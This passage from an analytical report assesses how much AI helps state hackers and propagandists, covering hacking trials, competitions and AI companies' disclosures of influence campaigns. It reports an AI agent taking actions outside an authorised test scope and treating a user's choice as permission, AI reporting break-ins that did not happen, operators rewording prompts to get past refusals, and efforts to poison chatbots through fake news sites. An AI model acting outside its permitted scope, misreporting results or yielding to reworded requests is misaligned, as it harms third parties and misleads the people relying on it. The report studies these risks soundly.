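Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI taught people some basics, or motivated them to keep going, but helped them less with carrying out the later steps. A trained intelligence officer would presumably gain little from this kind of help.

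Refusals also held participants back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people gained from models with safeguards, and a state could largely avoid those safeguards by running an open-weight model.

### What can a trial of 157 people detect?

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. The size of RAND's trial gives a rough idea of how large an effect it could have missed.

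Each group in the trial had about 78 people. If around half of them complete a task, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points. The margin for novices alone is wider, at about 22 points if they made up half the sample. A measured gain of 18 points among them would then be compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40, and the true gain would have to be about 32 points for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. These margins shrink when success rates are far from 50 per cent, but the trial could still easily have missed a moderate effect.

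The harder chains provide even less evidence about small or moderate effects. If none of 78 people with AI finishes a task, their true success rate could still be nearly 4 per cent. An increase from 1 to 4 per cent would matter to a group that attacks thousands of organisations, but a trial of this size would almost certainly not detect it.

The trial is good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into capable intruders within a working day, but it does little to rule out a smaller benefit.

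### What changed by April 2026?

In RAND's follow-up study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the original trial to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in that trial had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers wrote simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

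The follow-up recruited no novices, so it shows what the agent could do with an unskilled user's prompts but not whether real beginners would install it, choose a sensible target and notice when something had gone wrong. One model also used progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved time and money. Even so, these weaknesses are far too small to explain a change from almost no successes in eight hours to success on every challenge in under an hour.

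The models were newer than those in the trial, and they worked as agents instead of chatbots. RAND's comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but evidence from a 24-hour student hacking competition suggests that both matter. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors, who had access to an AI assistant. They also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges, using the same models.

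The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have come second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. The students were often the bottleneck because they relayed commands and output by hand, which an agent does itself. Many pasted in a challenge, ran whatever command the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1 per cent of its suggestions.

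Scores also depended on the model. The same agent software scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 but only 1,100 with Claude Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, which may have raised their scores slightly.

### A trial with agents and experienced testers

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of AI in penetration testing, the authorised hacking of an organisation to find its weaknesses. They recruited 40 people, most with sustained or extensive experience of this work, and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, and the other could not use any language model. Most of the AI group broke in.

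Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. They knew only one internet address and which parts of the network they were allowed to test. An outer zone held the public-facing systems, and a firewall separated it from the office, operations and core networks. Participants had to find their own route in, decide which leads to pursue and report any weaknesses they could demonstrate. Experts scored each valid finding from 1 point for minor information to 8 points for complete control of a system.

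| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Obtained findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the authorised area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would be very unlikely by chance. Yet the highest score came from someone without AI.

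AI mostly helped people get from the outer network into the internal one. All 40 people gained a foothold in the outer network, and those who reached the internal network obtained findings on about eight systems on average, whether or not they had AI.

### How large was the uplift?

The success rate for reaching the internal network was 65 per cent (13/20) with AI and 15 per cent (3/20) without it. AI raised the rate by 50 percentage points, making it about 4.3 times as high.

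With only 20 people in each group, both figures are imprecise. A rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives a standard error for the difference of

*√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.133*

The 95 per cent interval is about 24 to 76 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of 50. For the ratio, the usual method gives an interval of about 1.5 to 13.

A proper calculation must take account of the pairs. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the person with AI reached the internal network, and *c* the number in which only the person without AI did. The standard error is then

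*√(b + c − (b − c)² / 20) / 20*

Because the totals are 13 and 3, *b − c* is 10 and *c* can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The interval runs from about 28 to 72 points if *c* is 0, and from about 17 to 83 if *c* is 3. An exact test gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.02 across the four possibilities, so the difference is statistically significant however the successes fell within the pairs.

These intervals account for chance differences between people but not for differences between networks. Twelve of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network got in through the same finance application. On a network without that weakness, the uplift could have been much smaller. Two of the three people who succeeded without AI used a flaw in the network's gateway, a route that nobody with AI used successfully. The model seems to have directed people towards the attacks it was good at.

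The control group may also have been at an unusual disadvantage. In a separate survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, Yu and colleagues found that 95 per cent had used language models for this work in the past year. If the trial's participants had similar habits, those in the control group had to work without a familiar tool and might have done better if they had never relied on it.

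### What did the people add?

The agent working alone, with the same model, scored above the average for either group but did not break into any internal machine. It kept working on one application, where it found many weaknesses that did not get it any further. One human participant started with the same application but moved the model to the finance application when progress stalled, and found a way into the internal network there.

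This suggests that people helped by deciding when to try something else, but one run is very weak evidence. If an agent working alone had the same 65 per cent chance of getting inside as a person with AI, it would still fail about one time in three.

All 20 people with AI began by delegating the whole task. They then intervened a median of 44 times, or about once every 11 minutes. People who intervened more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Their interventions may have raised their scores, but an attack that is going well also gives its operator more decisions to make.

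Whether AI needs a person's help to hack may depend on the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is far from the strongest model of late 2026, and OpenAI's Astra models beat AISI's hardest cyber range without human help. When an agent can finish an attack alone, how much it helps the user depends less on their hacking skill and more on their access to the model.

### Mistakes and actions out of bounds

People with AI took 505 actions against systems they were not allowed to test, compared with 8 by people without it. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505, but 15 of the 20 people with AI took at least one such action. In one case, the model suggested an out-of-bounds network as an option, then treated the participant's choice of it as permission and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original limits.

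An AI agent that breaks the rules of a test could also cause problems for state hackers, even though they have no contract to obey. Intelligence services choose their targets carefully, and an agent that scans a neighbouring network could alert that network's defenders or draw the service into a country or company it wanted to leave alone.

AI also produced more claims to check. Experts in Yu and colleagues' study rejected 25.5 per cent of findings from people with AI and about 19 per cent of those from people without it. Some reports described a break-in that had not happened or named the wrong machine. People with AI still had nearly three times as many valid findings. For a spy, the main drawback is probably the time spent checking results, as it was for the operators of GTG-1002.

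### What competitions can and cannot show

Hacking competitions attract many more people than trials do. Hack The Box, which sells cyber training, ran a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Among teams that attempted any of the 36 challenges, about 73 per cent of AI teams and 46 per cent of human-only teams solved at least one.

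Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. The figure is this high partly because of how the company averaged its results. It calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to challenges that few people solve. Suppose 8 per cent of AI teams and 2 per cent of human teams solve one challenge, and 60 per cent of AI teams and 40 per cent of human teams solve another. The ratios are 4 and 1.5, with a mean of 2.75. But the AI teams' average solve rate, 34 per cent, is only 1.6 times the human teams' 21 per cent. Among teams that had solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box found solve rates of 27 per cent for AI teams and 16 per cent for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

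Even an accurate average would not measure uplift, because the teams chose whether to enter with AI. People who build and connect an AI agent for a competition are likely to be more skilled or better prepared than the average entrant. Some may have been professionals with a product to test. Tang and colleagues' best agent was a company's security assistant that had been among the top performers in NeuroGrid. Many of the 958 human-only teams, by contrast, may have entered casually, since more than half solved nothing.

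Comparing only the best teams does not solve this problem. Hack The Box found that the advantage fell to 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent of teams. If the company ranked the two groups separately, the top 5 per cent of AI teams was only six teams. AI may also have changed which teams reached the top, so the comparison may be between different kinds of people.

Reports of the competition even differ on speed. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43 per cent faster by median time across all teams that solved challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. Both could be true if a few very slow AI teams raised the average but barely affected the median. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable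 human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

Hack The Box's later report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, covers a 2026 competition for companies' security teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents, compared with 16 of the next 75. The company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents improved the teams' performance, since strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them.

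### Do beginners or experts gain more?

Trials with older AI generally suggest that beginners gain the most. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its original code. They had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two programs, using AI for one of the two, chosen at random. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98 per cent, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the AI sometimes misled them by reporting vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

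| Source | Kind of AI | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Chatbot | 22% more phases completed | 6% fewer |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Chatbots | 18 points more likely to finish the easiest chain | 5 points |
| Basque and colleagues | AI features in an analysis tool | About 98% better understanding | Little change |
| Hack The Box | Agents | – | 1.69 times the solve rate in the top 5%, against 3.2 times for all teams |

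Yu and colleagues found a large gain among experienced people, which seems to contradict this pattern. This may be partly because agents can do more than chatbots, but the difficulty of the task probably matters too. Experts have little room to improve on an easy task, and novices may fail at a very hard one even with help.

In the penetration-testing trial, AI multiplied the odds of reaching the internal network (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 10.5. Suppose it did the same for everyone, including a novice who would succeed 1 per cent of the time without AI and an elite hacker who would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

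| Person | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 10% | 9 | 9.6 |
| Tester in the trial | 15% | 65% | 50 | 4.3 |
| Elite hacker | 90% | 99% | 9 | 1.1 |

In this example, AI has the same effect on everyone's odds of success, but the novice's success rate rises most as a ratio and the tester's rises most in percentage points. On an easier network, the novice might start at 15 per cent and gain the most percentage points. AI's real effect probably varies from person to person, but the example shows that studies can disagree about who gains most because they use different tasks and measures.

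Skill with AI is also separate from skill at hacking. In Tang and colleagues' competition, 64 per cent of people with little hacking knowledge but plenty of AI experience achieved intermediate to high scores. Of those with little of either, 85 per cent solved one challenge or none. The highest scorers generally had both. AI novices received 91 per cent of the refusals and similar safety errors, partly because they made blunt requests. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much AI caused any of these differences, and some of the categories contained very few people.

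*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single beginner, one of its two authors, for almost a year. She found that an AI agent made it easier to get started by giving her an overview and some structure. This fits RAND's finding about onboarding, though one person's experience can't show how much beginners gain in general.

No trial has yet compared how much a strong late-2026 agent helps beginners and experts hack the same difficult network, with a control group for each. The claim that AI mainly helps beginners therefore still rests largely on tests of chatbots that are now out of date.

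### What this implies for states and their proxies

Experienced penetration testers resemble a skilled intelligence service more closely than RAND's novices do. But the testers without AI worked alone for eight hours. A state service has colleagues, its own tools and often months to spend on one target, and would probably get into many networks like this one without AI. AI would therefore likely improve its chances against a particular target by less than 50 points.

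The service could still handle many more targets. If each eight-hour attempt succeeds 15 per cent of the time, and attempts on similar networks are independent, getting into one takes about 53 hours of work on average. At 65 per cent, it takes about 12 hours. With the same number of operators, the service could break into roughly four times as many of these networks. Stronger models and custom scaffolds could raise that number, while better-defended targets could lower it.

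RAND's follow-up is the more relevant result for a weaker proxy, such as a contractor's junior staff or a group of sympathisers. It suggests that a group with little hacking skill can now exploit known flaws that it could not exploit with a chatbot in 2025. An agent could therefore give a proxy a new ability, whereas a skilled service would mostly save time. But the proxy would have more trouble recognising false results or a dead end, so it might gain less from the same agent on a complicated network.

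Like AISI's ranges, RAND's challenges had no active defenders, and the testers in Yu and colleagues' study scored points for what they found, regardless of how easily a defender could have detected them. This could make AI look more useful to a spy agency than it is, especially if the agency's hackers are too inexperienced to notice that an AI agent is exposing them.

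## How have states and their proxies used AI in influence campaigns?

Propagandists in China, Russia and Iran have used AI to write and translate posts, plan campaigns and draft reports for their superiors. Commercial firms have used it to run fake news sites and fake accounts for paying clients. AI has evidently helped these operators produce more, but few of their campaigns reached a large audience. Those that did mostly relied on broadcasters or accounts that already had a large audience.

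Much of the detail about these campaigns comes from AI companies, which can read the operators' prompts, including plans and internal reports that outsiders would never see. The table covers seven cases the companies published in 2026, with their Breakout Scale ratings.

| Campaign | Who was behind it | Output | Measured reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | A person associated with law enforcement described the work | More than 50,000 posts by one unit | Fewer than 150 posts had over 300 shares or comments | Not rated |
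| Chinese posts on US data centres and tariffs | Probably a government contractor, and a group with signs of police links | No total published | Little or no engagement | One |
| Russian state-media desks | Staff and contractors of state outlets | No total published | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; other text went out on air | Not rated |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia, no agency identified | No total published | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels | Low Three |
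| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | Three state propaganda institutions | Content in six languages, no total published | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards shared it | Three |
| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency, no government direction found | At least 8,913 articles | Little engagement | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | A Turkish technology company, no government client confirmed | About 1,000 fake accounts | No spread to genuine communities | Two |

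### China: status reports and bulk comments

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked in mid-October 2025 for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister soon after the request. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

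OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly used ChatGPT to edit reports on what they called "cyber special operations". Those reports described running open-weight models on local machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, for monitoring, translation and writing posts. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the posts it found online did not seem to come from its own models. It learned so much about the operation largely because this user edited the reports with ChatGPT.

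The reports described 300 operators in a single province, similar teams in other provinces and thousands of accounts. Officials reporting to superiors have a motive to exaggerate, but OpenAI found public traces of several of the activities, including posts from late October with a rare hashtag against Takaichi. Hardly anyone saw the posts. The most popular video had four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

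The rest of this work aimed to silence individual critics. Views are a poor measure of it because a threat can work even if only its target sees it. The user claimed that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, spread a fake obituary of the activist Jie Lijian, and filed thousands of false complaints against Hui Bo, a critic on X. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints.

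OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other groups that used ChatGPT to join American arguments about technology. One group asked for comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted these on X with links to genuine news stories. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also asked for code to automate logins and drafted a report on how to keep Facebook accounts active.

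The other group produced cartoons and comments criticising American tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Its members used the vocabulary of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. Connected accounts on X also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

OpenAI was therefore investigating attacks on itself and on an industry it depends on, so its account of the campaign's importance calls for some caution. Americans were already worried about data centres and energy prices, and those worries do not become foreign propaganda because foreign accounts repeat them. But OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaign's audience, rating the activity Category One and finding no evidence that it had spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

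### Russia: state newsrooms and a fake institute

Russia's state media already have journalists, broadcasters and readers, so they can use AI to add to their output without building an audience. Anthropic banned four accounts, which it tracks together as GTG-24015, whose users used Claude within this system. Anthropic has high confidence that their output went to state-owned and state-funded media, including Sputnik, RT and the news agency RIA Novosti.

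A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then ran the same story, so it seemed independently confirmed. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the former editor spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. A contractor wrote Spanish-language articles for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel, and an employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts.

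The operation used AI for translation and sub-editing. Anthropic says one person could produce what would normally take a team, but it does not know what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. Anthropic did not rate the operation on the Breakout scale, which fits this case poorly because the messages started in established media instead of spreading to them.

A related case in the Central African Republic did get a Category Four rating. Anthropic linked a Russian-speaking operator there to Politology, an influence unit that analysts believe Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled since late 2023. The operator used Claude to prepare daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and criteria for scoring the staff's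 articles. The operator scored the articles, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. The station could have reached its listeners without Claude, but AI reduced the work of filling its airtime and managing its employees.

The International Burke Institute, by contrast, had to build its reputation from nothing. It presents itself as an expert community based in Israel, and its website listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined that were linked to these experts had been copied from elsewhere. The institute credited a paper on migration to an Australian food scientist whose name resembles that of one of the real authors. It also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

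None of this core material came from OpenAI's models. The operators, who very likely worked from Russia, used ChatGPT to promote the institute on five platforms, reply to strangers on Substack and hide signs that they were Russian. They also used it to create German posts attacking Ukraine and the German government, and logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI does not name a Russian state body behind the campaign. People in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but their relationship to the operators is unclear.

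### Iran and the United Arab Emirates: running the office

The Iranian operators used Claude for planning and administration as much as for writing. Anthropic banned three accounts, tracked as GTG-34001, and tied each to a state institution:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry
- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad
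- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization

Claude drafted manuals, campaign plans, sets of fake personas and lists of people to target. One user had it prepare a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The operators also gave it government intelligence bulletins, which it turned into articles and posts in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English. To hide the source, they presented the material as the work of foreign writers or ordinary citizens. One user wrote that Iran's cultural attachés should be "the director" rather than "the narrator". During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Bina user attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

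Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because the content appeared on several platforms. Those sharing it included sympathetic channels on the Iranian messaging service Eitaa, so the material did circulate, though perhaps mostly among people who already agreed with it. The Mashhad office also employed dozens of activists and paid for promotion on more than 100 Iranian channels, so AI was one part of a large and expensive programme.

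A campaign for the United Arab Emirates used AI similarly. One person gave Claude a file of instructions aimed at dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and Claude followed them across hundreds of sessions. It helped manage about 300 fake influencer accounts, profile 18 members of the European Parliament, and draft testimony for the UN Human Rights Council that avoided mentioning the Emirates. Anthropic linked the operation to Emirati officials with high confidence and rated it Category Three.

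### Influence for hire

Commercial operators sell similar services to anyone who pays. A state can hire them and deny involvement, but so can a political party, a company or a rich individual. A campaign that serves a government's interests is therefore weak evidence that the government ordered it.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran a network of about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic tracks as GTG-54002. The company's software sent Claude requests in a fixed format and received finished web pages, with set lengths and internal links to improve the sites' search rankings. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from genuine journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters. Around 70 X accounts matching the sites promoted the articles,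 and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them.

The network mainly targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its coverage of Congo generally favoured the Congolese government in its conflict with Rwanda, which led Anthropic to suspect that the network had a customer with a stake in the conflict. Many of the network's first followers on X also had links to Congo, which makes the suspicion more plausible. But the 318 articles about Congo were less than 4 per cent of the known total, so an interest in that conflict cannot explain the whole network. Anthropic could not identify a customer and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

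BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold the Malaysian election platform, GTG-84005. The company used Claude to build software that combined census data with millions of voter records and suggested messages on race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. The platform also managed fake X accounts, with a "warm-up" period to make them look real before use. The operators fabricated dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil-society groups of wrongdoing.

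The platform's news site, *Malaysia Pulse*, took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media, removed the attribution and presented them as Malaysian reporting. This helped spread those states' messages, but copying articles is not evidence that either government directed it. The operators also asked for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The company tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded.

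Artificial views also make reach harder to measure. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but most of these may have come from accounts the platform controlled. A client could easily mistake these figures for public support.

### More output, but how many readers?

The best comparison of AI text with other causes of reach comes from a Russian content farm linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views. The least popular was posted by an account with 827 followers and got 57 views. The first account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got at least 2,600 times as many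 views. Because the texts were similar, follower numbers probably explain most of the gap, though six tweets cannot establish an exact relationship.

Operators can also reach people through real news outlets. Another ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles that appeared on African news sites, many under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin" who does not seem to exist. OpenAI rated this campaign at the low end of Category Four because some editors published the articles, even though the campaign's largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. The rating is weak evidence of how many people read the articles.

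Low reach was already a problem for the pro-Chinese network "Spamouflage Dragon" in 2020. Chinese operators now have AI to write their posts, but in the unit that reported more than 50,000 posts, at most 0.3 per cent got more than 300 shares or comments.

The companies' cases may understate how much AI can increase a campaign's reach. Anthropic often bans operators while they are still preparing a campaign, and it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. The companies may also miss campaigns that run entirely on open-weight models and operators who are more careful.

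The companies also count articles and accounts without a baseline, so they do not measure uplift in output. The Russian newsrooms had translators and editors before they used Claude, and the Chinese police effort still employs hundreds of people. The claim that one user replaced a whole team is an expert estimate, but it is reasonable for translation and routine articles. The gain was probably larger for small commercial operators, who could run dozens of sites without hiring writers for each.

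Refusals slowed some operators but rarely stopped them. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. In the Central African Republic, an operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. The Malaysian operators negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building the same tools. A ban can interrupt more work than a refusal, but the operator may move to another model.

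### GoLaxy, Storm-1516 and the Pravda network

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, GoLaxy had built a system that collected social media data, profiled individuals and used AI to write messages tailored to each one. It had also compiled files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company disputed this account. Internal documents are good evidence of what a company wanted to build or sell, but they do not show that its messages persuaded anyone.

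Storm-1516, a Russian operation named by Microsoft, has attracted more attention. In May 2025 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, attributed to it 77 operations carried out over about 18 months. Storm-1516 uses some AI-generated text and video, but it also hires actors for staged testimony and passes stories through fake news sites and influencers. In late 2023, American politicians repeated its false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts for him. Their repetition of the story would meet the test for Category Five. The story depended on forged documents and well-connected people willing to repeat it, which an operator could have arranged without AI.

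The Pravda network consists of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram posts in dozens of languages. Few people visit them, and some researchers suspect that the network's real purpose is to get its claims into chatbots, either through the text that developers use to train models or through the web pages that chatbots search before answering.

Two studies from 2025 differ widely on how well this works. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited the network.

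The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to produce disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues found that links to the network appeared mostly on narrow topics that better sources had hardly covered. A chatbot searching for an obscure rumour may find little except the sites where it started. The network can therefore affect some answers, but these findings are weak evidence that it has changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects. Both studies predate the models of late 2026.

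### The November 2026 US midterms

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, US officials were still worried that foreign states might "groom" chatbots, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). Officials also feared that Russia, China and Iran would use AI to plan campaigns against the midterms, as they had against other targets. In mid-October it was not clear that they were doing so, although Russia was already running the most aggressive online campaigns around the vote.

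A classified intelligence assessment reached Congress at about the same time. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described it to reporters, according to Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*. He said Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and weaken trust in the vote, and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence campaigns, but that no country was trying to hack election systems or change votes. Himes and his colleague Mark Warner are Democrats describing efforts against their own party, and the public cannot read the assessment. But their account fits what the intelligence agencies found for the 2024 election, when Russia, China and Iran ran influence campaigns but the agencies found no successful interference, according to Matishak (2026), in *No evidence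 of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*.

These findings concern activity and intent, so neither the existence of propaganda campaigns nor the absence of hacked voting systems shows whether propaganda influenced voters. The accounts of the midterms also date from before polling day, so they cannot cover the final weeks. The government may have been less able to spot activity than in earlier elections. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that federal cooperation with state officials and industry had weakened.

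### The MI6 chief's warning

On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned of more "cognitive warfare". She said that Russia was dramatically increasing its misinformation budget and that AI would scale up "personalised manipulation". The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that she cited a fake story about a call between British Prime Minister Andy Burnham and French President Emmanuel Macron.

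That story illustrates Russian disinformation better than it illustrates the use of AI. It began as a supposed transcript posted on the blogging site Medium by an account that had 16 followers two days later. According to Meduza's (2026) reconstruction, a pro-war Telegram channel and a Russian war correspondent wrote about it within minutes of each other on the evening of 2 December, and the state news agencies RIA Novosti and TASS followed immediately. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman soon condemned the two leaders. Sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that the idea came from the Agency for Social Design, whose strategists work for Russia's presidential administration.

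The forgery was crude. Lisova (2026), in *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript*, noted grammatical errors in both the Japanese text and its English translation. Whoever wrote it may have used AI, but there is no public evidence of this, and a person could easily have written two pages of invented dialogue. Two days after the story broke, Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors, according to CBS News' *France, U.K. call Russia's claim of annexation discussion a "crude attempt at disinformation"* (2026). Russian state media and officials did most of the spreading, so if this diplomatic response did put the forgery in Category Six, the rating would reflect the Russian government's power to create news more than the forgery's power to persuade.

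Metreweli may have secret evidence for her forecast, and some public evidence supports her warning about personalised manipulation. GoLaxy's documents describe a system for this. The clearest case of such manipulation in practice comes from people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin. They used Claude to analyse about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and discuss politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. In the Russian cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, the operators wrote mainly for news audiences, radio listeners and social media followers, and seldom for individuals.

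## Does AI make influence campaigns more effective?

A campaign becomes more effective if it publishes more, persuades more of its readers or reaches more people. AI clearly helps campaigns publish more. It is also persuasive in experiments, and more persuasive than human experts in long text conversations. But there is little evidence that it helps covert campaigns reach more people, and a campaign that few people see gains little from being more persuasive.

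### More output

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence network. On 20 September 2023, its operators stopped copying other outlets' articles and began using AI to rewrite them. They inadvertently revealed this by publishing notes from the model, one of which named OpenAI's GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's output before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The earlier articles provide a baseline, which AI companies' reports of misuse lack.

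After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before a two-month slump that preceded the switch. Wack and colleagues left the slump out of the baseline because including it would have made the gain look larger. The operators also used AI to translate Russian state media, slant stories from mainstream outlets and score possible source articles, presumably to help choose between them.

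The site's range of topics seems to have widened too, although the main measure of this is questionable. Wack and colleagues sorted the text into 28 topics and calculated an entropy for each article:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article on topic *i*, so an article on a single topic scores 0. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which means that individual articles mixed more topics, but doesn't show that the site as a whole covered more. The wider choice of sources after the switch is better evidence of broader coverage across the site.

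The 2.4-fold increase is a rare measurement of AI's effect on a real propaganda operation, but it comes from one site with no comparison site. The operators may also have hired staff or received more money at the same time, which could explain some of the increase. But GPT-3 is now a very old model, so a site that made the same switch today might gain more.

DC Weekly may not have been short of articles to begin with. It averaged about 650 a week over the eight months, much of it by copying and pasting. Around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The agency used a team of 400, so AI could save a similar operation a lot of labour. But most of DC Weekly's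 articles probably served only to make the site look genuine, so that it could pass off as news more than a dozen invented stories, including the one about the Ukrainian president's yachts.

### Are AI articles more persuasive?

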